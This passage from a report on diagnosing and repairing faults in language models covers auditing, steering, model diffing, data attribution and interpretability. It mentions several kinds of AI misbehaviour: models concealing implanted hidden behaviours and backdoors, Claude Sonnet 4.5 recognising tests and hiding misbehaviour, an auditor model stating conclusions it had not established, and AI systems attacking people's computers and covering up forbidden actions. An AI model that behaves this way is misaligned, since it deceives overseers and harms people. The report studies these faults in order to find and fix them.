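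The auditor can be wrong too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to find hidden behaviours by talking to other models. With their first two reward schemes, it learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions that it hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations and including models with no hidden behaviours largely solved the problem. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored 72.7 for audit quality with very few false alarms, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench as a benchmark of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Auditing systems in production use still largely fail on it when the models have had extra training to conceal their behaviour.

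Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built from interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring what models don't put into words. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so investigators learn less from reading their outputs. An engineer fixing a fault needs to understand only enough of the network to find the cause and choose a correction.

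### Steering

Once researchers have found a direction associated with a behaviour, they can try to change the behaviour without further training. They usually compute a steering vector v by averaging the activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. They can also use the average difference between two versions of a model, or a feature's direction from a crosscoder. While the model runs, they replace each activation h at a chosen layer with

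h + αv,

where a positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. Alternatively, they remove the direction completely by replacing h with

h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v.

Let v be (2, 0). If h is (3, 4), steering with α = −1 gives (1, 4) and removal gives (0, 4). If h is (0.5, 4), removal again gives (0, 4), but steering gives (−1.5, 4), pushing the component along v well past zero. Steering changes every activation by the same amount, even where the behaviour was hardly present, which is one source of side effects. Removal subtracts only the component that an activation already has along v, but it also deletes anything else the network represents along that direction.

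Steering works well in some demonstrations. Shone and Dunlap found that the fixed output vectors of neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. Jiralerspong and Bricken could switch on and off a mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. But when they steered against Llama's feature for American superiority, the resulting behaviour made no clear sense.

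A less favourable test concerned models that somebody else has modified. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals, and that person could also have added a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoored models worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user with a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

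Researchers have also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so engineers need to read its written answers before they use steering as a patch.

### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher replaced some of a faulty model's internal outputs with those of the original model. The faulty model was a version of Qwen2.5 7B with a small adapter that made it give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 groups of neurons), ran both models side by side on each prompt, and copied the outputs of chosen units from the original into the faulty model.

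The researcher started with the 200 units that the adapter had apparently changed most and tested each separately on multiple-choice medical questions. The researcher then combined the best, keeping a unit only if it made the medical answers safer without lowering performance on science questions too much. This left 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. Another language model then judged written answers to 36 new questions and was not told which repair had produced each answer.

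| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe answers added to the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Copying the heads almost restored the original behaviour, and the model still got full marks on the science questions with every method. Removing a single direction restored much less, probably because the fault involved many units that each contributed a little. The crosscoder found no feature specific to the faulty model. Ordinary crosscoders like this one tend to miss small changes, so the result isn't evidence against newer designs.

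The units that the adapter changed most were not those that affected behaviour most (rank correlation −0.167). An engineer who tried to repair the fault by looking first at the largest weight changes would have started in the wrong places.

The opposite experiment, adding the "bad advice" direction to the original model, was less successful. The model's average preference for safe options on multiple-choice questions fell from 25.1 to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before. Adding a random direction of the same size left 12 safe. The multiple-choice score was again misleading, this time because it exaggerated the effect.

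These results are worked examples more than measurements, because they come from two models, one training run of each and a few dozen questions. In the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the search at first found almost nothing. After the researcher loosened the limit on changes to the science score, copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. The method requires holding both versions of the model in memory and having a test that already provokes the fault. It also assumes that the two versions use their activations in the same way, which is plausible when an adapter leaves the original weights fixed but less certain after a long RL run.

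A related trial showed that a repair can cause a new fault. The researcher switched off a set of units to weaken sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness. On two-choice questions, the share of answers that indicated psychopathy then rose from 9 to 35 per cent, and the share that indicated narcissism rose from 20 to 36 per cent. The assistant's polite character may have been suppressing these traits. Nobody would have noticed the increases if the tests had covered only the three targeted traits.

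### Reading several modifications at once

A network that has gone through many changes presents a further difficulty. If h₀ is an activation in the original model and hₙ is the same activation after n modifications, then

hₙ − h₀ = (h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (hₙ − hₙ₋₁).

An engineer who has a copy of the network from each stage can examine each change separately. If she has only the first and last copies, she sees only the sum of the changes, in which a large change can hide a small one and opposite changes can cancel out. In the travel insurer's assistant, this sum combines fine-tuning, the edit to the deadline, unlearning and quantisation.

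The edit would be especially hard to find by averaging over random text. If it changes an activation by 5, but only on the one text in 10,000 that concerns claims deadlines, the average changes by just 0.0005. An edit that affected every text would be easy to see. A crosscoder could in principle find the narrow edit, but only if its training text included enough questions about claims deadlines.

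In one experiment, Minder and colleagues compared ten chat models that had learned false facts with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as when it compared each model with the chat model it was trained from, although the trace was weaker. This is encouraging because one broad round of training did not hide a later narrow one. But the narrow change came last and dominated the difference, so the result provides little evidence about whether the agent could identify an older change after several newer ones.

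The most direct way to test whether accumulated changes make a network harder to diagnose would be to start with one known fault and add one, two, four and eight unrelated modifications in different orders. Researchers would measure how often and how quickly an auditor found the fault. They would also have to keep the fault equally visible in the model's behaviour, as Szablewski and colleagues did. Otherwise, the auditor might fail only because a later change had weakened the fault. None of the experiments described here varied the number of modifications in this way.

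## How much expert work does a repair take?

Finding the cause of a fault is becoming much less work for teams that have the training data. Experienced people still have to decide what counts as a fault and whether a correction is acceptable. Model diffing and automated auditors help with only part of a repair. Someone first has to notice the problem and reproduce it reliably, and after finding the cause, the team has to choose a correction and check that it has not damaged anything else.

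### Days on the calendar and hours of work

Company postmortems mostly give dates, which show how long a repair took but not how many people worked on it. The table combines such dates with one estimate of labour and older figures from the industrial projects that Arpteg and colleagues studied.

| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | About two days after release |
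| Noticing to correcting | Word limit in Claude Code's system prompt | Four days from adding the line to removing it |
| Locating the cause | Shuffled data in a real-estate model | Several days |
| Locating the cause | Blurred output in a weather model | Two weeks and several hundred experiments |
| Locating the cause | One circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a short prompt | A few hours of human effort |
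| Correcting | Return to the previous GPT-4o | About 24 hours |
| Checking | Word limit in Claude Code's prompt, before release | Several weeks of tests, which missed the fault |

Only the figure for tracing circuits measures labour. A circuit is a set of internal parts that together produce a behaviour, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that this work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Models now often reason over thousands of words. If the effort grew in proportion, a prompt 100 times as long would take a few hundred hours. Anthropic wrote that it would need to improve both the method and how people interpret the results, perhaps with help from AI.

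Anthropic used one later attempt, the tool that puts activations into words, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it helped diagnose several behaviours and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The team checked these findings with independent methods, which adds work.

The evidence on how much work it takes to reproduce a fault is anecdotal, with no comparable timings. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test was expanded to 500. The small sample can explain the changed ranking. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, a score from 36 independent samples has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared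 with about 2 for 500 samples. A team using the smaller test could spend days investigating a difference that was only noise.

Rare faults also take many attempts to reproduce. If the travel insurer's assistant gives the old deadline in 1 per cent of conversations, its engineers need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. A computer can easily make those attempts once somebody has worked out what kind of question to ask.

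### Tracing a fault to its training data

Engineers can also look for the cause of a fault in the training examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes such a search for a fault that arose unintentionally in OLMo 2 7B. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied with them, but only when they came with an instruction about form, such as a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Without the word limit, both versions of the model refused. An engineer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed the change.

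The search starts from 150 requests that the earlier model refused and the later one answered. The researchers ran both sets of responses through the earlier model and computed a direction b in the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. For each pair in the preference data, they similarly subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one, giving a vector d. They ranked the pairs by

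(b · d) / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose b is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the score is 24 / 25, or 0.96. If the developers swap the labels on that pair, d becomes (−4, −3) and the score becomes −0.96. Swapping the labels makes the pair push the model away from compliance, whereas removing the pair would only stop it from pushing the model towards compliance.

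The highest score in the real data was 0.59. In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for something harmful or explicit, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse, so training on the dataset had rewarded both compliance and refusal. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

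| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No harm on mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Leave out data from 4 of the 20 models that generated it | 84% | No drop in mathematics |

This is strong evidence that the data caused much of the fault, because the researchers changed the data and measured a retrained model. The repair is still imprecise, because it covers 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the dataset, and many of them may have been harmless.

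Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for asking GPT-5 mini to judge every pair, but both of those methods did better when the team removed only a small number of pairs. The $30 also excludes the work of building b. To find suitable requests, the team generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from each version of the model, both with and without the instruction about form. GPT-5 mini then scored all of the roughly 3.2 million answers. This probably cost far more than ranking the dataset, and every attempted correction also required another round of preference training.

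The fault was also fairly easy to trace, since anyone who read the top-ranked pairs could see what was wrong with them. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that asking a language model to judge the documents can work well when they plainly show the behaviour, but that the search becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. For example, a model trained on another model's answers can inherit an unwanted trait even after developers remove the answers that obviously display it, and no single remaining answer would then look responsible.

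### Predicting what a model will learn

Goodfire's later work tries to find faults before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Their method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular behaviour, unlike forecasting methods that need a person to say what to measure.

They ran both responses in each pair through a model before its preference training and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were active. They then grouped features that tended to be active together, and pairs whose responses had similar content. A feature scores 1 for a pair if it is noticeably active only on the preferred response, −1 if only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. To make the prediction, they compared the average score within a group of pairs with the average outside it.

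For example, suppose that in pairs about crime stories, a refusal feature is active only on the preferred response 10 per cent of the time and only on the rejected response 60 per cent of the time. Its average score is −0.5. If its average in the other pairs is −0.1, the difference is −0.4, which suggests that the model will learn to refuse less when asked for crime stories. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes tendencies found across the whole dataset, such as longer preferred responses.

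Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and compared its actual changes with these predictions. The predictions accounted for most of the variation for broad groups of features, with an R² of 0.9. R² fell to 0.58 for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. Such prompts often made up about 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. Both figures come from prompts in the same dataset, so they do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

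The search found several faults that few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of pairs that rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Another group rewarded flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions. General sycophancy tests had given roughly neutral results, so they would have missed the flattery.

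A third group increased the number of links in answers on sensitive topics. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that nearly all the addresses were invented. Before that check, the change had looked like an improvement, because people asking for help might want links. The method detected the change in behaviour, but a person had to decide that it was a fault.

To test the corrections, the team planted a known fault. They rewrote responses to 5 per cent of the prompts in the SFT data to mention goblins, and added preference pairs that favoured goblins for another 5 per cent. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated test questions. Four different corrections made during preference training greatly reduced these mentions.

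One of these corrections, reward shaping, follows from a formula for preference training. In the ideal case, training changes the original probability π₀ of a response y to a prompt x into

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β),

where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. Reward shaping replaces r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted trait and λ is a setting.

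Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, the one with a goblin gets 1 more point of reward from the data, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the goblin answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If s is 1 for the goblin answer and 0 for the other, setting λ to 1 cancels the advantage and keeps the probability at 50 per cent, while setting λ to 2 lowers it to 12 per cent. Reward shaping can therefore push a model further than the data would. It was also the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

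Goodfire says that its pipeline both identified and removed the goblins. The experiment is better evidence of removal than of identification, because the researchers knew which trait they had planted and built their measure of it from separate examples. An engineer facing an unknown fault would not know what to look for or have such examples to build a measure from.

The corrections also worked less well on faults that the researchers had not planted. Of the four that were tied to particular prompts, only invented links showed a statistically significant drop, and they still remained above their earlier level. Even after the researchers filtered out the objectionable fan fiction, preference training still made it more common. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. When they targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods had the side effect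 of reducing others, such as emojis and tables.

Reporting these unsuccessful repairs makes the paper more credible than listing only successes would, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method. The company is building it into Silico, a product for people who train models, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

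Access to the data matters at least as much as the tool. Ai2 (2026), which made Dolci, says the researchers used its individual preference pairs, intermediate versions of the model, training recipes and tests. The travel insurer has its own 5,000 conversations but none of this material for the model it downloaded. If the fault came from the original developer's training, the insurer's engineers would have none of the relevant data to search.

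### How much must engineers understand?

Goodfire's researchers greatly reduced the fault in OLMo 2 without working out how the network responds to a harmful request with a word limit. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much that sort of repair can fix.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for trying to understand networks completely. Testing a model from the outside is like debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, programmers can see what the program is doing and often discover several wrong assumptions at once.

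Gao is also concerned with how long repairs last. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works has little idea which later changes will break it again, because they don't know why the repair works. Knowing why matters especially for a network whose owners will keep editing, fine-tuning and compressing it.

In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the resulting circuit with a day's work. But the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the one-day figure does not apply to existing commercial models. Gao concedes that all current techniques score zero on the strictest available tests of understanding.

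A reply to the essay calls full understanding unattainable because a model holds more detail about the world than a person can keep in mind. Breaking the task into separate questions doesn't solve this, since a perfect answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment may understate what that part normally does.

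Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from seeking complete explanations. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends choosing a specific problem with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends more complex methods only when these fail. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that they help researchers discover unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it. Goodfire's two projects fit this advice. It used a simple difference in activations to trace a known fault and a sparse autoencoder to look for unknown ones.

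Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers did not need a full account of the network to discover that the tests were misleading.

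This is good evidence that partial understanding can be enough for a diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about repairs, since the steering had to work only during the audit, not after later training.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent were. He presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, an engineer who can interpret every neuron still has to find out which ones produce a fault and what else depends on them.

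Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and particular incidents needed to be investigated and explained to the public. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was representing internally when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision.

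The pragmatic approach has so far worked better for finding the cause of a particular fault. Gao's argument is stronger when engineers need to know whether a correction will last through the next ten modifications. Engineers usually repeat the tests after each modification instead of trying to predict this, which shifts much of the work from diagnosis to checking.

### What AI agents can take over

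AI agents can already do some of the searching and experimenting. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

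That is an impressive result for finding a correction. But the failures were measurable, which means people had already noticed them, decided they were bad and found a way to score them. With a score, an agent can try corrections and keep what works.

Models did much worse when they had to judge research in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave them 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives 50 per cent with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

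Choosing a research proposal differs from choosing a repair, and the experts did not always agree, but both tasks depend on predicting which approach is worth trying. Agents can partly make up for poor predictions by running more experiments, as long as each one takes little time and compute and has a clear score. This is harder when each attempt requires days of retraining.

Agents can also watch for trouble during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent for writing code that serves models. In October, agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so this help can be expensive even when it saves time.

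At a success rate of 79 per cent, about one monitoring task in five fails, and someone has to find out which ones. Even an agent that succeeds at monitoring may miss a fault if it watches the wrong measure. In the run that Verma describes, an agent that watched only the reward would have reported steady progress for 1,302 steps and missed the fault.

### Who decides what to correct

If computers do more of the searching, subject experts may be able to make more of the decisions. Fazl Barez has proposed research towards tools that would let domain experts direct corrections without relying on machine-learning specialists at every step. With such tools, a claims handler at the insurer could mark an answer as wrong, explain the rule, and receive several possible corrections with their test results.

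An agent could then try the question in hundreds of phrasings, compare the edited model with the earlier copy, and test whether changing the system prompt works better than another edit. Reproducing a known fault and searching for its cause are starting to need little expert work when the model's owner has the earlier versions and the data. The same is true of proposing corrections when a good test exists. Repeating known tests mostly takes computing time.

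The claims handler would still have to say what a good answer is. Suppose a customer had her accident 59 days ago, but she was in hospital for three weeks and her documents will arrive late. The assistant could state the deadline correctly and still mislead her about whether to file now. Somebody who understands claims has to notice this case, decide how the assistant should answer, and add the case to the tests. If a correction fixes this case but makes the assistant slightly worse at explaining medical cover, an engineer then has to judge whether it is good enough to release.

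## Is the difficulty built into deep learning?

Part of the difficulty probably comes from how developers train networks today. Researchers have produced small networks with tidier internal structure by changing what gradient descent optimises, though nobody has shown that this makes a large language model easier to maintain. The extent to which the difficulty is built into deep learning limits what better tools can achieve. An agent that finds the cause of a fault overnight may save an engineer weeks, but if the network's structure ties that fault to other behaviour, correcting it is as risky as before.

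### Three different claims

Someone who calls neural networks inherently hard to maintain could mean three different things.

The capability claim is that any system able to do what a modern language model does would be as hard to maintain, however people built it. An equally capable system that engineers could easily correct would refute the claim. Two small systems with the same behaviour, one much easier to change than the other, would be weaker evidence against it, because they would show that behaviour alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

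The gradient-descent claim is narrower. It attributes the difficulty to the training procedure, so it would apply to every network trained by gradient descent. A network trained this way but with well-separated internal components would be evidence against the claim, especially if engineers could modify the network with few side effects.

According to the practice claim, large networks are entangled because of current choices of data, objective and architecture. The claim would be doubtful if developers changed these choices substantially and large networks stayed just as entangled. But developers can always try other choices, so the claim is hard to refute, and the lack of a refutation is little reason to believe it.

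The capability claim has some support outside engineering. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review. He thinks tools, possibly AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable parts. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, by having them solve puzzles based on those concepts. Their performance on the puzzles improved, but it is hard to say how completely they understood the concepts.

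But understanding a system and modifying it are different problems, and a large amount of knowledge doesn't by itself make a system hard to change. A telephone directory holds more than anyone can remember, yet a clerk can correct one number without changing the rest.

Facts in a language model bear on one another, unlike entries in a directory. When the travel insurer extends its deadline to 60 days, the answer to a customer on day 40 should change too, so some edits ought to affect related answers. This does not justify stranger side effects. Tulu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code because a customer used the word "elucidate", which no task requires.

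### More features than neurons

The best structural argument that entanglement is unavoidable is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A feature is anything the network represents, such as "this text is in French". With one neuron per feature, a layer of 4,096 neurons could represent only 4,096 features. A network can exceed that limit by giving each feature a direction (a particular combination of activations) and letting the directions overlap slightly.

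Three features can share two activations if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. When A alone is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. When A and B are present together, they interfere.

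| Situation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B alone, after an engineer deletes A's direction | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If each of three features is present independently in 1 per cent of texts, two or more appear together in only about 0.03 per cent, so the network loses very little by adding the third. Anthropic's researchers explained in a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this is why superposition can arise naturally in training when the useful features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent.

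In the last row of the table, the engineer meant to remove only A but also weakened B by a quarter. One deletion would do far less damage in a real network. Two random directions among 4,096 activations typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so deleting one would lower the reading of the other by about 0.02 per cent. But the losses add up, and after 400 deletions of random directions, the readings of the remaining features would have fallen by about 10 per cent on average. Features with related meanings may overlap much more than random ones.

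Under this argument, any system with limited capacity and many rarely used facts would benefit from packing them together, whether or not it was trained by gradient descent. Because the argument depends on capacity being limited, a developer might get some separation by using a larger network. The argument also assumes that real networks pack unrelated features together, which researchers now dispute.

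### The argument over legible neurons

Much of the original evidence came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the older interpretation that cats and cars had no apparent underlying feature in common and just happened to be represented by the same neuron.

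Nick Cammarata helped establish that reading but now rejects it. After re-examining InceptionV1, he concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cat faces and cars. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which reports on his interview with MIT Technology Review.

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought it was hidden there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

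He proposes that neurons grow by what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The essay's most persuasive evidence is an experiment that could have contradicted its argument. If a lack of room forces unrelated features into the same neuron, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and they were broadly interpretable at every size. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence about an image network, but it may not apply to language models, which have to store many more arbitrary facts.

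For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate sets. About 90 per cent of these sets had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it.

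Newsroom America reports three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay barely more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and complained that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it changed the overall picture of interpretability very little. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

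Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look. Labelling each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of neurons produce one answer, just as a person can know what every word in a contract means without being able to work out what the contract requires.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, offers a reply to part of Potts's objection. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a second model used the descriptions to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison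 passages were random text, which made the test easier than if they had covered similar subjects. The team also acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic.

All of those sparsity figures came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An engineer tracing a fault in the larger model would therefore have more neurons to examine, which makes it harder to work on by this measure.

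In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems outside the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not help much there.

Any claim that a network is easy to interpret also needs a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which the standard brain-scan analysis of the time appeared to show social emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers can guard against this kind of error by running the same analysis on an untrained network and counting how many of its neurons also receive a neat description.

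Superposition could also occur outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that language models compress features in the hidden state, which all the layers share, because they need compression more there and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata's neurons could all be legible while edits still interfered through the hidden state.

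Some information also exists only in combinations of activations. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes days of the week arranged in a loop. If Monday is at 0 degrees and the other days follow at equal intervals, Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.62, so a researcher who looked only at that coordinate could not tell them apart.

Anthropic's companion studies of neurons offer the most useful evidence for maintenance because they test interventions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Facts were therefore distributed even though the network was readable. An engineer could understand every neuron involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and still be unable to change that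 fact by editing just one.

Nanda's verdict is therefore about right for maintenance. Legible neurons weaken the case that a network's workings can't be understood by inspecting it, and they should make diagnosis easier. But they don't show that an engineer can change one behaviour without affecting related ones.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network could have legible parts and still arrange them badly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can perform well without being well organised internally. They call the bad arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another, for example when changing the hair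 colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

The evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to inspect completely. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces one picture, which is its complete behaviour. Each hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see each step in how the network builds the final picture.

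One such network draws a skull. It comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from them. The algorithm altered the weights of the networks that drew the pictures and could also add neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing its computation, then used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The outputs were practically identical, but the neurons in the evolved network formed simple, regular patterns, while those in the trained network were disorganised.

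The researchers also ran weight sweeps, in which they changed a single weight step by step, held all the others fixed and redrew the picture each time. Ideally, one weight would control one meaningful property, such as how far the mouth opens, and leave the rest of the skull unchanged. The better-organised networks came much closer to this ideal.

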